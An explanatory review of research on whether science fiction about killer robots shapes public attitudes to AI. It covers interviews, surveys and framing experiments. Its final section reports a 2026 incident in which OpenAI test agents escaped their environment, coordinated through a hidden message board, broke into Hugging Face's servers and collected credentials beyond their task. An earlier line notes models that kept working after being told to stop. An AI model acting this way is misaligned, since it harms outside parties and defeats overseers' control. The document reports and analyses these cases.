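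### Imagining a disaster without expecting it

Most students didn't expect the disasters they described. One said she first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection didn't think things would turn out like that. Students usually thought that films take a real problem and greatly exaggerate it. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. Students typically placed the very bad futures 100 to 200 years away and thought moderately good ones, with robots helping around the house, were more achievable.

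If people judged probability only by how easily a scene came to mind, these students would have expected the robot war more than the smart home, but they didn't. The films may still have affected their expectations. Many students thought milder versions of the problems in films could be real, and a person who starts from extermination and tones it down may end up imagining a more serious danger than one who starts from today's software. We can't tell from the interviews whether that happened, because nobody knows what the students would have expected if they had never heard of the Terminator.

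Putting the danger a century or two away also makes it seem less urgent. Vicsek and Pinter are concerned that dramatic, distant risks draw attention away from nearer ones, such as biased algorithms and lost jobs, which have no equally memorable story. They also point out that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film. Some AI models have kept working after being told to stop, and a listener may decide not to worry because this sounds like *Terminator 2*.

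A few students went further and became more positive about AI because they found the films' portrayals excessively negative. Vicsek and Pinter call this a boomerang effect. In a survey, such reactions would partly offset those of viewers whom the same films had frightened, so the films could appear to have no effect on average.

### After ChatGPT

In the first wave, many students had no direct experience of advanced AI. Several had used only basic assistants such as Siri, which they didn't consider real AI, and films were often their main source of ideas. By the second wave, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they relied more on what they had seen these systems do. They also talked more about misinformation, job losses and unfair automated decisions. Students in the first wave had often assumed that AI would not produce real art for the foreseeable future, but this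 assumption had largely disappeared by the second.

Some students thought a fluent chatbot made the films look less far-fetched, while others felt that using one had shown them how much the films exaggerate. Using AI also didn't make good futures easy to imagine. Students who drew on their own experience often described a world much like the present with more convenient technology.

The smaller role of films fits the idea that people use fiction when they have little else to go on. Hughes and Kitzinger similarly suggest that people may not have needed a story to think about GM crops because they already knew what food meant to them. But the two waves of interviews in Budapest involved different students, and the news about AI had also changed between them, so the interviews can't isolate the effect of using ChatGPT.

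Sixty students in one capital city can't represent the public. Vicsek and Pintér note that young and educated people may fear AI less than others do, and that their participants had probably seen more dystopian stories than older generations. The students' references came from Western popular culture, mostly Hollywood, so people elsewhere who watch the same films may use them in similar ways. Pintér, reviewing English-language research up to 2025, also concludes that fiction's influence on lay people is complex and depends heavily on context, but this isn't independent support because Pintér also worked on the interviews. Few of the students could have had an AI agent of their own to compare with the ones in films, since the interviews ended in February 2025, a year before Summer Yue's agent deleted her email.

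## Do people who watch more science fiction fear AI more?

The Budapest interviews show how students use films to think about AI, but they included too few people to compare viewers with non-viewers. Researchers have surveyed several thousand people, mostly in the United States, and have usually found that frequent viewers of science fiction are at least as favourable to AI and robots as everyone else. The main exception is that people who remember many robot villains are somewhat more likely to expect robots to become a threat.

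### Viewers who favour AI

In March 2020, a University of Delaware team surveyed about 1,900 American adults chosen to represent the country. Of those who frequently watched science fiction, 67% wanted more AI development, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch it. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to benefit society. These percentages come from questions about people's habits and opinions, not from the survey's experiment with scary and gentle pictures of AI.

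The team found another 12-point gap. Among people who used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa, 63% supported developing AI, against 51% of those who didn't. Many of the science fiction fans probably also used voice assistants, and a general liking for gadgets could explain both gaps.

In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) analysed the same survey more carefully. They combined three questions, on developing AI, funding research and banning AI, into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support). After they adjusted for age, education, income, politics, religion, deference to scientists, reliance on technology and several other differences between people, each step up a four-point scale of science fiction viewing was associated with only 0.04 points more support. The most frequent viewers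 would therefore score about 0.12 points higher than the least frequent, a difference too small to distinguish statistically from zero.

The team also went back to 1,205 of the same people in September and October 2020, to see whether those who had watched more science fiction in March had since changed their minds. Their views had changed little, if at all. The estimate was 0.02 points per step, or 0.06 between the most and least frequent viewers, and the margin of error for the latter ran from about 0.12 points less support to 0.24 points more. A large loss of support over those six months is therefore unlikely. This comparison can't detect earlier effects, because if someone saw *Terminator 2* at twelve and has distrusted computers ever since, that distrust was already in the March score.

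Science fiction did matter in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans had a predicted score of 2.89 and non-viewers 2.30, while among people who never followed it, the two groups scored almost the same. Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly positive news about AI made the menacing stories look exaggerated. But fans who regularly talked about new technology had a lower predicted score (1.77) than fans who never did (2.65), perhaps because frightening machines are more fun to talk about than helpful ones.

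Adding the combinations to the model explained less than one extra percentage point of the differences between people, even though these gaps look large. The combinations also tend to cancel each other out. By the published coefficients, someone who watches science fiction, follows technology news and talks about technology nearly every day would score only 0.09 points higher than someone who seldom does any of these things.

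The researchers also asked people for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, but only 35 of the 1,936 people named the Terminator or Skynet. Frequent viewers were more likely than others to mention a fictional machine, but no more likely to describe AI as a danger that gets out of hand. People who described it that way supported AI 0.26 points less. Mentioning a fictional machine made no detectable difference to support, which fits the idea that "Skynet" is often shorthand for a person's opinion and not the source of it.

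### Robot films and robot villains

Two European teams found links of almost identical strength that point in opposite directions.

Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of twelve robot films they had seen. Nearly half of the participants were at a London screening of *Blade Runner* in June 2010, though the organisers had not told the audience which film they would see. The others answered online later that year. People who had seen more of the films tended to be less negative about robots. The correlation was −0.28, so film viewing accounted statistically for about 8% of the variation in attitudes.

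*Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E* were each linked to viewers' attitudes to AI, and all three have likeable robots. Having seen *The Terminator* made no detectable difference.

Horstmann and Krämer (2019), in *Great Expectations?*, first interviewed 13 students. Nine mentioned robot films, and seven mentioned a fear of robots rising against people. The researchers then surveyed 433 people online, mostly young, well educated and female. For 16 films and series, respondents reported which robot characters they remembered and whether they saw them as good or bad. Nine characters emerged as villains, including HAL 9000, Ultron from the *Avengers* films and Schwarzenegger's Terminator.

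People who knew more of these villains agreed more strongly with statements such as "Robots will try to free themselves from humans". The standardised coefficient, which can be read roughly like a correlation, was 0.28. Each extra villain was associated with a score 0.08 points higher on a five-point scale, so a person who knew all nine would score about 0.7 points higher than a person who knew none. This difference is noticeable, but all the factors the researchers measured, including technical interest and contact with real robots, together explained less than 6% of the variation in these expectations.

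Horstmann and Krämer's survey design probably strengthened the link. They wrote the statements about threats to match common science fiction plots, and respondents reached these statements after answering a long series of questions about fictional robots. Someone who has just spent several minutes remembering HAL and the Cylons may find a robot revolt easier to picture. Horstmann and Krämer acknowledge that the fixed question order could have affected the answers.

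They also measured general anxiety about humanoid robots, with statements such as "I don't know why, but humanoid robots scare me." Knowledge of villains made no clear difference to this anxiety, but interest in technology did. People who enjoyed technical devices more tended to be less anxious (−0.32). A fan may therefore half expect a robot uprising and still be happy to have a robot at home.

### Older people who remember more robots

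Older adults' views of robots matter because robot makers hope to sell them machines that fetch water and remind them to take pills. Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016) surveyed 379 Americans with an average age of 66 for *The Hollywood robot syndrome*. People who recalled more film robots were less anxious about robots, and those who recalled robots that looked human or aroused sympathy tended to have more positive attitudes.

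The robots' friendliness did not fully explain the pattern. According to Penn State's *Hooray for Hollywood robots*, it held whatever the characters were like, and the Terminator was among those people recalled most often. Waddell called this one of the most surprising results.

But participants could list at most three films, and everyone listed at least one. Of the participants, 160 remembered one film, 129 remembered two and 90 remembered three. The survey therefore compares people who remember one robot film with people who remember two or three, and it can't show how either group differs from people who have never seen one. People who listed more films could also have better memories or love cinema more.

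*Optimus Primed* partly repeated this survey with adults of all ages and counted characters from books and games as well as films. A very small test found no link between the number of characters people recalled and their opinions of a real robot, but sympathy for the characters again mattered. The result for sympathy has therefore held up better than the one for the number of robots.

Penn State reports that in other research on older people, participants felt most comfortable with robots as helpers and butlers, and Sundar warned that machines with almost human autonomy might frighten them. In effect, they preferred Rosey to Skynet, but this doesn't show that either character taught them the preference, because most people would rather have a helper than a rival regardless of what they watch.

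### People who find the films realistic

Believing that entertainment portrays AI realistically may affect people's fear of AI more than how much they watch. For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020, asking where they got their information about AI and whether entertainment portrayed it realistically. People who got information from entertainment were no more likely than others to say that AI could take over the world.

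Nader and colleagues report that people who considered the portrayals realistic were 1.3 times more likely to believe AI could take over the world. Of the 455 people who found the portrayals realistic, 108 (24%) held this belief, compared with 33 (19%) of the 175 who found them unrealistic. If the two groups did not really differ, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this big about one time in five.

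The other differences were larger, and most of them were not about fear:

| | Found portrayals realistic | Found them unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic about AI's future, among those who took a side | 83% | 64% |
| Could feel affection for an AI, among those who took a side | 42% | 15% |
| Said AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| Said AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |

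The people who took the films most seriously were more hopeful about AI and less likely to mention two existing dangers. Nader and colleagues suspect that films focus on killer robots and love stories, while the news covers jobs and privacy. We can't tell from the answers which belief came first, because someone who already thinks AI could seize power has good reason to call *The Terminator* realistic.

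### Why the surveys disagree

The researchers all asked about fiction and attitudes, but they measured quite different things.

| Survey | Measure of fiction | Measure of attitude | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brewer and colleagues | How often people watch science fiction | Support for AI | None detectable overall |
| Riek and colleagues | Robot films seen, out of twelve | Negative attitudes to robots | More films, less negative |
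| Horstmann and Krämer | Robot villains known | Expecting robots to become a threat | More villains, more threat |
| Sundar and colleagues | Robot films recalled, up to three | Anxiety about robots | More films, less anxiety |
| Nader and colleagues | Entertainment as a source of information | Belief that AI could take over | None detectable |

The most difficult problem is that people choose what they watch. Riek and colleagues point out that fans of robot films may have been interested in technology to begin with. A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a town has 100 technology enthusiasts, 60 of whom watch science fiction, and 100 other people, 20 of whom watch it. Suppose also that 75% of the enthusiasts and 45% of the others favour AI, and that films have no effect on anyone's opinion.

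The town then has 80 viewers, of whom 54 (45 enthusiasts and 9 others) favour AI, or 67.5%. Of the 120 non-viewers, 66 (30 enthusiasts and 36 others) favour it, or 55%. This gap is almost exactly the same as the one in the Delaware survey, although the films did not cause it.

The same arithmetic means the surveys can't rule out that the films reduce support for AI. If watching science fiction lowered support by five percentage points among viewers of both kinds, 62.5% of the viewers would still favour AI, and they would still look like the friendlier group.

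Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing people with similar backgrounds and interests. When Brewer and colleagues did this, viewing no longer had a clear link with support, which suggests that much of the original gap came from who watches science fiction rather than from what they saw. Questioning the same people again months later also helps, because it shows whose opinions changed. Neither method is as good as randomly choosing who sees a film.

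Another difficulty is that "science fiction" includes both Skynet and WALL-E. When Nader and colleagues asked which images of AI came to mind, 647 people chose helpful robots and 527 chose killer robots. Even the *Terminator* films divided opinion, with 35% calling their portrayal of AI negative, 16% positive and 40% mixed. In Horstmann and Krämer's survey, the average person knew roughly four likeable robots and three villains. Asking how often someone watches science fiction doesn't separate these portrayals, so opposite influences could cancel out.

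Support for AI is also not the opposite of fear. Someone who thinks AI could escape human control might want the government to pay for more research for that reason, which counts as support on Brewer and colleagues' scale. Someone else might oppose AI because it threatens their job but find the idea of a robot uprising ridiculous.

In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of uploading human minds to computers and of terraforming, which means making other planets fit to live on. Neither technology exists yet. The link held for uploading even though the television series *Black Mirror* has shown uploaded minds as prisoners and torture victims. On a scale from 0 to 4, each step up in viewing went with 0.31 points more support for uploading and 0.16 for terraforming, after allowing for background and news habits. For terraforming,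 how absorbed people felt in the stories mainly explained the link.

Fiction may make a strange technology seem exciting or possible even when the plot ends badly. But people who already like the idea of living on Mars may seek out stories about it, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations. The result may not apply to AI, because terraforming, unlike AI, threatens hardly anyone's job.

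### Surveys since chatbots spread

The main surveys on AI and robots all predate ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. People then had little direct experience of AI or robots to compare with fiction. Only 46 of Horstmann and Krämer's 433 respondents had ever had contact with a social robot, meaning one that can talk and interact with people. Riek and colleagues collected their answers in 2010, before Apple built Siri into the iPhone.

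The link could have weakened or strengthened since then. If people rely on films mainly when they have nothing else to go on, as the Budapest interviews suggest, daily use of a chatbot should weaken it. But some of the students thought talking to a fluent machine made the films more believable, and the link could have grown stronger for people like them.

The newer surveys of fiction and AI are too small to decide between these possibilities. In *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence*, Santos, Silva and colleagues asked 121 people about real and fictional AI after ChatGPT's release, but they recruited whoever was easy to reach. In *Shaping Machines in Our Image*, Harit and Tewari (2026) surveyed 151 computer science and humanities students at one Indian university. With 151 people, researchers can't tell a correlation weaker than about 0.16 from chance, and links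 between viewing habits and opinions are often weaker than that.

In a better survey, researchers would ask about AI before mentioning any films, count villains and helpers separately, and measure support separately from expected danger. They would also survey the same people again a year later and record how much each person had used chatbots or AI agents in the meantime. Brewer and colleagues' survey, which ended in October 2020, is still the closest to this for AI.

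## Do pictures and films of threatening or friendly machines change opinions in experiments?

In an experiment, researchers decide at random who sees what. This lets them separate a film's effect on viewers from the kind of people who choose to watch it, which they can't do with a survey. In the made-up town of 100 technology enthusiasts and 100 other people, they could toss a coin for each person and send about half of each group to see *The Terminator*. If the people who saw it then liked AI less than those who didn't, a love of gadgets couldn't explain the difference. Researchers have run experiments of this kind with pictures, labels, headlines and whole films, and have mostly found small changes in opinion.

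### Skynet and Siri in sixteen groups

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, built an experiment into the Delaware survey of March 2020. All 1,936 participants read a short definition of AI. Some also saw pictures of menacing film machines: the Skynet logo, a Terminator, and Ultron from the *Avengers* films. Others saw pictures of either two real personal robots with mildly humanlike bodies or an Amazon Echo speaker and the Siri logo. The rest saw no pictures.

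The researchers also varied the text beside the definition, using two frames. A frame presents an issue in a way that makes some aspects stand out and suggests how to judge it. The hopeful frame mentioned safer and better lives, while the threatening frame mentioned many dangers and added that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Some participants read both frames and some read neither. Four kinds of text and four kinds of picture made sixteen combinations, each seen by about 120 people. Everyone then answered the three questions that produce the support score, from 0 to 4.

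| What people saw | Average support |
|---|---|
| Hopeful text, averaged over all pictures | 2.59 |
| No added text, averaged over all pictures | 2.50 |
| Threatening text, averaged over all pictures | 2.41 |
| Hopeful text with Siri and the Echo | 2.70 |
| Threatening text with Skynet and Ultron | 2.22 |

The pictures had no detectable effect by themselves. If they did nothing, differences as large as the observed ones would still occur by chance about one time in four. The text had a small effect. People who read the hopeful frame scored 0.18 points higher than people who read the threatening one, though neither group differed clearly from people who read no frame.

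But the effect of the pictures depended on the text they came with, which statisticians call an interaction. Support differed by 0.48 points between people who saw the hopeful text with Siri and those who saw the threatening text with Skynet and Ultron. If text and pictures had worked independently, the gap would have been about 0.18 points, because the pictures had no overall effect on support. The threatening text scored 2.41 on average, but only 2.22 next to Skynet and Ultron.

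The 0.48 figure probably exaggerates the effect, because it compares the highest of sixteen averages with the lowest. With groups of this size and answers this varied, chance alone would typically separate the top and bottom groups by about 0.3 points. But the top and bottom groups were the ones anybody would have predicted, and the test of the whole pattern gave a result that chance would produce only about one time in a hundred. The interaction is probably real but small. It accounts for about 1% of the variation in support.

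Even the people who saw Skynet and read about the end of humanity slightly favoured AI on average, since 2 is the neutral point on the scale.

Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may not have known what to conclude from the pictures alone. That is easy to believe of a logo, which means nothing to someone who doesn't recognise it, and a fan may look at a Terminator with affection. Both would know how to take the picture if it came with a sentence about the end of humanity. Picture editors' Terminator photos, which Sam Altman complained about, may therefore do little harm, but only if the article underneath is calm.

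### Does it help to call them killer robots?

Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's decision, often call them "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of scaring the public with science fiction. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, tested the effect of such wording in a survey of 1,000 US citizens, which she describes on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva. She asked what they thought of letting machines choose targets, using dry military language about weapons for half of them and the phrase "lethal robots" for the other half. A second question, about the campaign for a ban, used "autonomous weapons" for one half and "killer robots" for the other. The wording made almost no difference to either answer. Most people opposed the weapons, nearly 40% of them strongly, and most supported the campaign.

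Carpenter and Kevin Young then ran another test, which they summarise in Good Authority, a political science site. They were responding to Ed Finn, who had argued in the New York Times that stories about killer robots influence decisions about AI. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which Hollywood films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half afterwards.

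Neither the label nor the reminder changed opinion in the sample as a whole. These results are experimental because Young and Carpenter assigned both at random. They also found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, but this is only a correlation, like those in the surveys, because they did not assign the films people had seen.

The third finding is that, among the heaviest viewers, those who got the reminder were more opposed to the weapons than those who didn't. Because the reminder was assigned at random, this is some evidence that thinking about the films made these fans more hostile to the weapons at that moment, but not that the films had made them hostile in the first place. The finding also concerns a small part of the sample, and examining subgroups gives researchers more chances to find a difference by luck.

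An effect on fans may not be visible in the whole sample. Suppose one person in ten is a devoted fan and the reminder raises opposition among fans by 20 percentage points. Opposition in the whole sample would rise by 2 points, which is too small to detect in a survey comparing two groups of 500, where the margin of error is about 6 points.

The fans in this experiment need not disagree with those in the Delaware survey, who were more in favour of developing AI than other people. Someone can want more AI and still not want it to decide whom to kill. Anyone who has learned a lesson from *Terminator 2* about giving computers control of weapons might well hold both opinions.

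When Young and Carpenter let people explain their views on autonomous weapons in their own words, respondents gave moral and tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction. Michael Horowitz reports in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that support rises when the question presents the weapons as more necessary. Unlike a new name for the weapons, a claim that soldiers need them gives people a reason to change their minds.

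### A whole film about a robot carer

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues had 56 students watch an entire film. Twenty-nine saw *Robot and Frank* (2012), which features something close to a robot maid. The robot looks after an ageing jewel thief who is losing his memory, and he makes friends with it. The other 27 saw *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a comedy with no robots about a man who claims to have built a time machine. Everyone filled in a questionnaire straight after the film and another about two weeks later.

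Seeing the robot in one film gave students a much clearer idea of what such machines might do for old people. They scored 1.00 point higher on a five-point scale than students who had not seen it, and 0.97 points higher two weeks later.

It did not clearly make the students more willing to use a robot or get one for a relative. They were 0.16 points more willing, with a margin of error from about a third of a point less willing to two-thirds of a point more. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a fairly large increase in willingness.

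Appel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that science fiction leads to greater acceptance, because they found an indirect path from the film to willingness. It has three links:

1. Seeing the robot film raised the clarity of people's ideas by 1.00 point.
2. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 points more agreement that such robots fit one's own principles.
3. Each extra point of agreement went with 0.79 points more willingness to use one.

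Multiplying the three links gives 1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 = 0.30 points of extra willingness. But the researchers randomly assigned only the film, so only the first link is experimental. The other two are correlations among the students' answers, and the last is close to a tautology, since a student who disagrees with "I am reluctant to imagine service robots which support elderly people" is more likely to say that they would use one. The indirect path of 0.30 is also larger than the total effect of 0.16, so if it is real, something else about the film must have lowered willingness. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a technology can also put people off it.

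The students found the two films almost equally absorbing, with average scores of 5.18 and 5.21 out of 7, and the results hardly changed when the researchers took absorption into account. So there was no sign that this absorption, known as narrative transportation, affected the students' opinions, though 56 students are too few to rule it out.

Form may matter as well as content. In an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, people who read a short story about a robot found it less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it. Appel and colleagues also describe work suggesting a limit to what people take from science fiction. Readers used facts from a story to answer questions about the real world, but they did so less when the story's setting was fantastic than when it was ordinary.

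*Robot and Frank* can't show what effect a frightening film would have, but Stein and Banks compared positive and negative portrayals of humanoid robots. They reason that watching a robot on screen is a little like meeting a member of an unfamiliar group, so a pleasant or unpleasant encounter may affect what people think of the group's other members. Besides the slight changes in people's mental models, they found small changes in how much distance people wanted to keep from humanoid robots. As with *Robot and Frank*, watching changed people's picture of a robot more than their settled opinions.

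### The same robots, presented as real or invented

In a doctoral thesis, *Attitudes toward robots*, Naneva (2021) tried to isolate the effect of fiction itself. People in an online experiment watched the same silent seven-minute video, in which robots do the shopping and help elderly people at home. Naneva told half of them that it came from a short science fiction film and that the robots were remote-controlled props. She told the other half that it was a documentary about existing robots, which was closer to the truth.

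People who thought they were watching a documentary felt more favorable about using the robots (an average of 3.79 against 3.24) and were less negative about interacting with robots in general. They were not clearly less anxious about the robots in the video (2.61 against 2.77). There was no difference on a word-sorting test, which tries to detect attitudes that people don't report by measuring how quickly they pair robots with pleasant words.

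A gap of 0.55 points is large by the standards of this research, but there are two reasons for caution. First, more than half of the people told that the video was science fiction thought the robots were real, and more than half of those told it was a documentary thought it was fiction. Second, Naneva excluded 94 of the 230 participants, 70 of them for spending less than 18 seconds on the page that explained what the video was. The limit is sensible, since nobody can absorb 180 words in less time, but Naneva set it after seeing how long people had spent. Excluding two-fifths of the participants may have left groups that differ in ways random assignment would have prevented.

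A second experiment used still pictures. People who had looked at real robots, such as Honda's Asimo, did better on the word-sorting test than people who had looked at fictional ones, such as C-3PO, but their stated opinions did not clearly differ. The first experiment had found the reverse, a clear effect on stated opinions but not on the test. Naneva points out that the real robots may have looked more like the silhouettes in the sorting test, which would have made the task easier.

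Unlike the others, the video experiment still suggests that people may think less of a helpful, obedient robot because they believe it is fictional. If so, a friendly film robot would do less to improve people's opinion of robots than a real one that does the same chores. But Naneva had no group that watched the video without an explanation, so it is impossible to tell whether the word "fiction" lowered people's opinion or "documentary" raised it.

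### Do stories of doom distract from present harms?

Some critics worry less about whether films frighten people than about what the films lead them to overlook. In HIIG's *Terminator won't save us* (2018), Isabella Hermann, a political scientist in Berlin, argues that science fiction about robots is really about human beings, including their wish to create life, their fear of being destroyed by it, and their treatment of outsiders. Such stories need an almighty machine, while real AI is a tool that people use to translate documents and choose job applicants, and it has different problems. Hermann gives the example of software that predicts where crime will happen. It is trained on old records, so if the police used to concentrate on Black Americans, it sends them back to the same people.

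In *Strong and weak AI narratives*, Bory and Natale (2024) argue more generally that public debate should centre on "weak" AI narratives, which concern systems that exist, rather than "strong" ones, which concern conscious machines or wars between machines and people. An interviewee in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* similarly said that thought experiments about very powerful AI are vivid and easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make what they describe the greatest risk.

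Others direct the same objection at serious warnings. *Big bang, low bar* recounts and replies to a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that told its readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the objection's claim about cause and effect. If talk of extinction and investment in AI both increased in 2023, the talk may have attracted the investment, but ChatGPT could also have caused both. Even if the talk did increase investment, it wouldn't follow that people paid less attention to biased software.

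Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract ordinary people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

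The warnings raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point. But people in every group still thought present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, were more likely than catastrophes.

If doom distracts people, those who read about it should also have become less worried about present harms. Only one result supports this. In the second experiment, people who had read the warnings rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed the threshold for significance once Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all 69 were false, tests with the usual 5% threshold would be expected to confirm three or four of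 them by chance. In the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, people who had read the warnings rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Worries about AI may even reinforce each other. In the first experiment, reading about extinction also made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, argues that people who start to worry about one danger from AI usually worry more about the others. The third experiment only weakly supported this idea.

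Hoes and Gilardi tested sober news about catastrophe, while Hermann was writing about films. People who read that scientists fear extinction may conclude that AI deserves attention in general, but a film about killer robots might make a program that sorts job applications look harmless by comparison. The three experiments don't rule that out.

The experiments also measured concern among individuals, who can rate as many dangers highly as they like. Parliamentary committees and foundations have limited time and money, so they have to choose between dangers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the findings as evidence against the idea that worrying about one danger distracts individuals from others, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The findings don't refute critics who were thinking of governments, but those critics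 need evidence about governments.

Stories of doom may also fail to get anyone to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises more reliably when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Most of the researchers work for organisations that run campaigns or try to influence public debate on AI, so they have a professional interest in the answer, but also a good reason to get it right.

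### One picture after decades of films

Most of the Delaware participants who saw no pictures had presumably spent years among films, posters and jokes about killer robots, as had those who saw the Terminator. The experiment therefore measured the effect of one more picture. That picture would change nothing if *The Terminator* and its imitators had already made everybody as suspicious of AI as they were ever going to be, or if such films had never had any influence. We can't tell from a lack of effect which of these happened.

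The opposite mistake is to multiply a small effect by the number of films a person sees. Suppose that one frightening film lowers a person's support for AI by 0.1 points, and that the person sees one a month for twenty years. If the effects simply added up, support would fall by 24 points on a scale that has only four, so they must fade or level off. If half of the remaining effect faded every month, the total would never exceed 0.2 points, however many films the person saw. To tell which happens, researchers need to know how long an effect lasts, but most of these experiments ended within the hour. The exception is the *Robot and Frank* experiment, which covered a fortnight. The lasting effect there was on people's ideas of a robot, not on their willingness to use one.

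Brief experiments are good evidence against the popular belief that a picture of the Terminator at the top of an article is enough to turn readers against AI, but we can learn little from them about how growing up with such pictures affects children.

The age of the experiments matters too. Bingaman and colleagues questioned people in March 2020, when few had a settled opinion of AI. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which isn't about AI risk, suggests why that could be important. It tested personalised simulations designed to make two long-term problems feel close. On satellite security, which most people have hardly thought about, the simulations moved opinion by more than half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ. On science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage, they moved it by at most 0.16 standard deviations. Familiarity may not explain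 the gap, because the two subjects differ in other ways. If it does, a Skynet picture should affect people less in late 2026, when they hear about AI every day, than it did in 2020.

These simulations also made both problems feel close more reliably than they changed people's opinions, a pattern similar to the one in the film experiments.

Recent experimenters have focused more on words and simulations than on films. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tests whether humanlike descriptions of AI affect people's views. Participants answer questions before and after reading a packet of news features and technical material, so the researchers can see who changed their mind. This is more realistic exposure than a single sentence in a survey. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose going further, with immersive simulations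 in which people try out different versions of a future technology. They acknowledge serious threats to the validity of such experiments. An obvious one is that people may behave differently in a simulated future than in a real one.

Researchers could run a better test by recruiting several hundred people and sending each of them a film every month. One group would get films about hostile machines, another would get films about helpful ones, and a third would get films with no machines in them. The researchers would ask participants about AI before the first film, after the last, and again a year later. Even this would cover only a small fraction of a lifetime's viewing, and the researchers couldn't stop people in the third group from watching films about machines at home.

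## How do journalists, officials, campaigners and AI companies use these images?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Associated Press then reported a nickname for 22 July, "Skynet Day", in a story by Laurie Kellman and Lindsey Bahr that ABC News published as *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026). The version on the website of WTOP, a Washington radio station, calls the name "the new shorthand" but quotes nobody using it, so it may not have spread far beyond the story.

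People reacted to the break-in on 22 July, "Skynet Day", but the agents did nothing special that day. Most of the break-in took place over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, was the first to describe it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system that had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company did not yet know whose agents they were. In the comments under the post, one reader wrote, "Literally the plot of terminator 2", and another replied, "Terminator 3, but yeah." The correction is fair, because Skynet spreads through the internet in the third film, released in 2003.

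Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the agents ran on its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one. It had been testing how well the models could hack, and had reduced their usual tendency to refuse such work. It described them as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In each test task, an agent had to find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before the incident. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had found a way to leave one another messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed in these messages were among those 198. Agents that got stuck began to look for solutions on the internet, which they were not supposed to be able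 to reach, and then on other companies' servers.

Most of the agents had already worked out the answer they needed from material about the test that they found online. The same material suggested that the grading also checked whether an agent had found the answer in the proper way. These agents carried on attacking Hugging Face, but OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attacks did not improve their scores.

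OpenAI staff missed several chances to notice what the agents were doing. One team saw an agent using the message board in late May. In early July, staff rebuilt the overloaded system that hosted the board and wiped the board without understanding what it was. By 8 July, agents had set up another. An alert led to an investigation on 19 July, a week after the break-in.

### How far the comparison holds

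Nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' task in the test was to break into particular targets, and some of them wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One paused for that reason, then continued when another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Like Skynet's operators, OpenAI's staff gave a capable system a job and found out late that it was doing something else.

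The agents also gathered passwords and access they did not need for their own tasks, because these might be useful to the group. This is close to what the argument from instrumental convergence predicts. As in the films, the system had no body and worked through a network of machines.

The incident differs from the Skynet story at least as much as it resembles it. The agents had no moment of awakening and no quarrel with humanity, and they did not break into Hugging Face to save themselves. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the tests and locked the main model away. Skynet turns on people while in ordinary service, whereas these agents were running without the safeguards OpenAI gives its customers. In a later test, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions made attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely.

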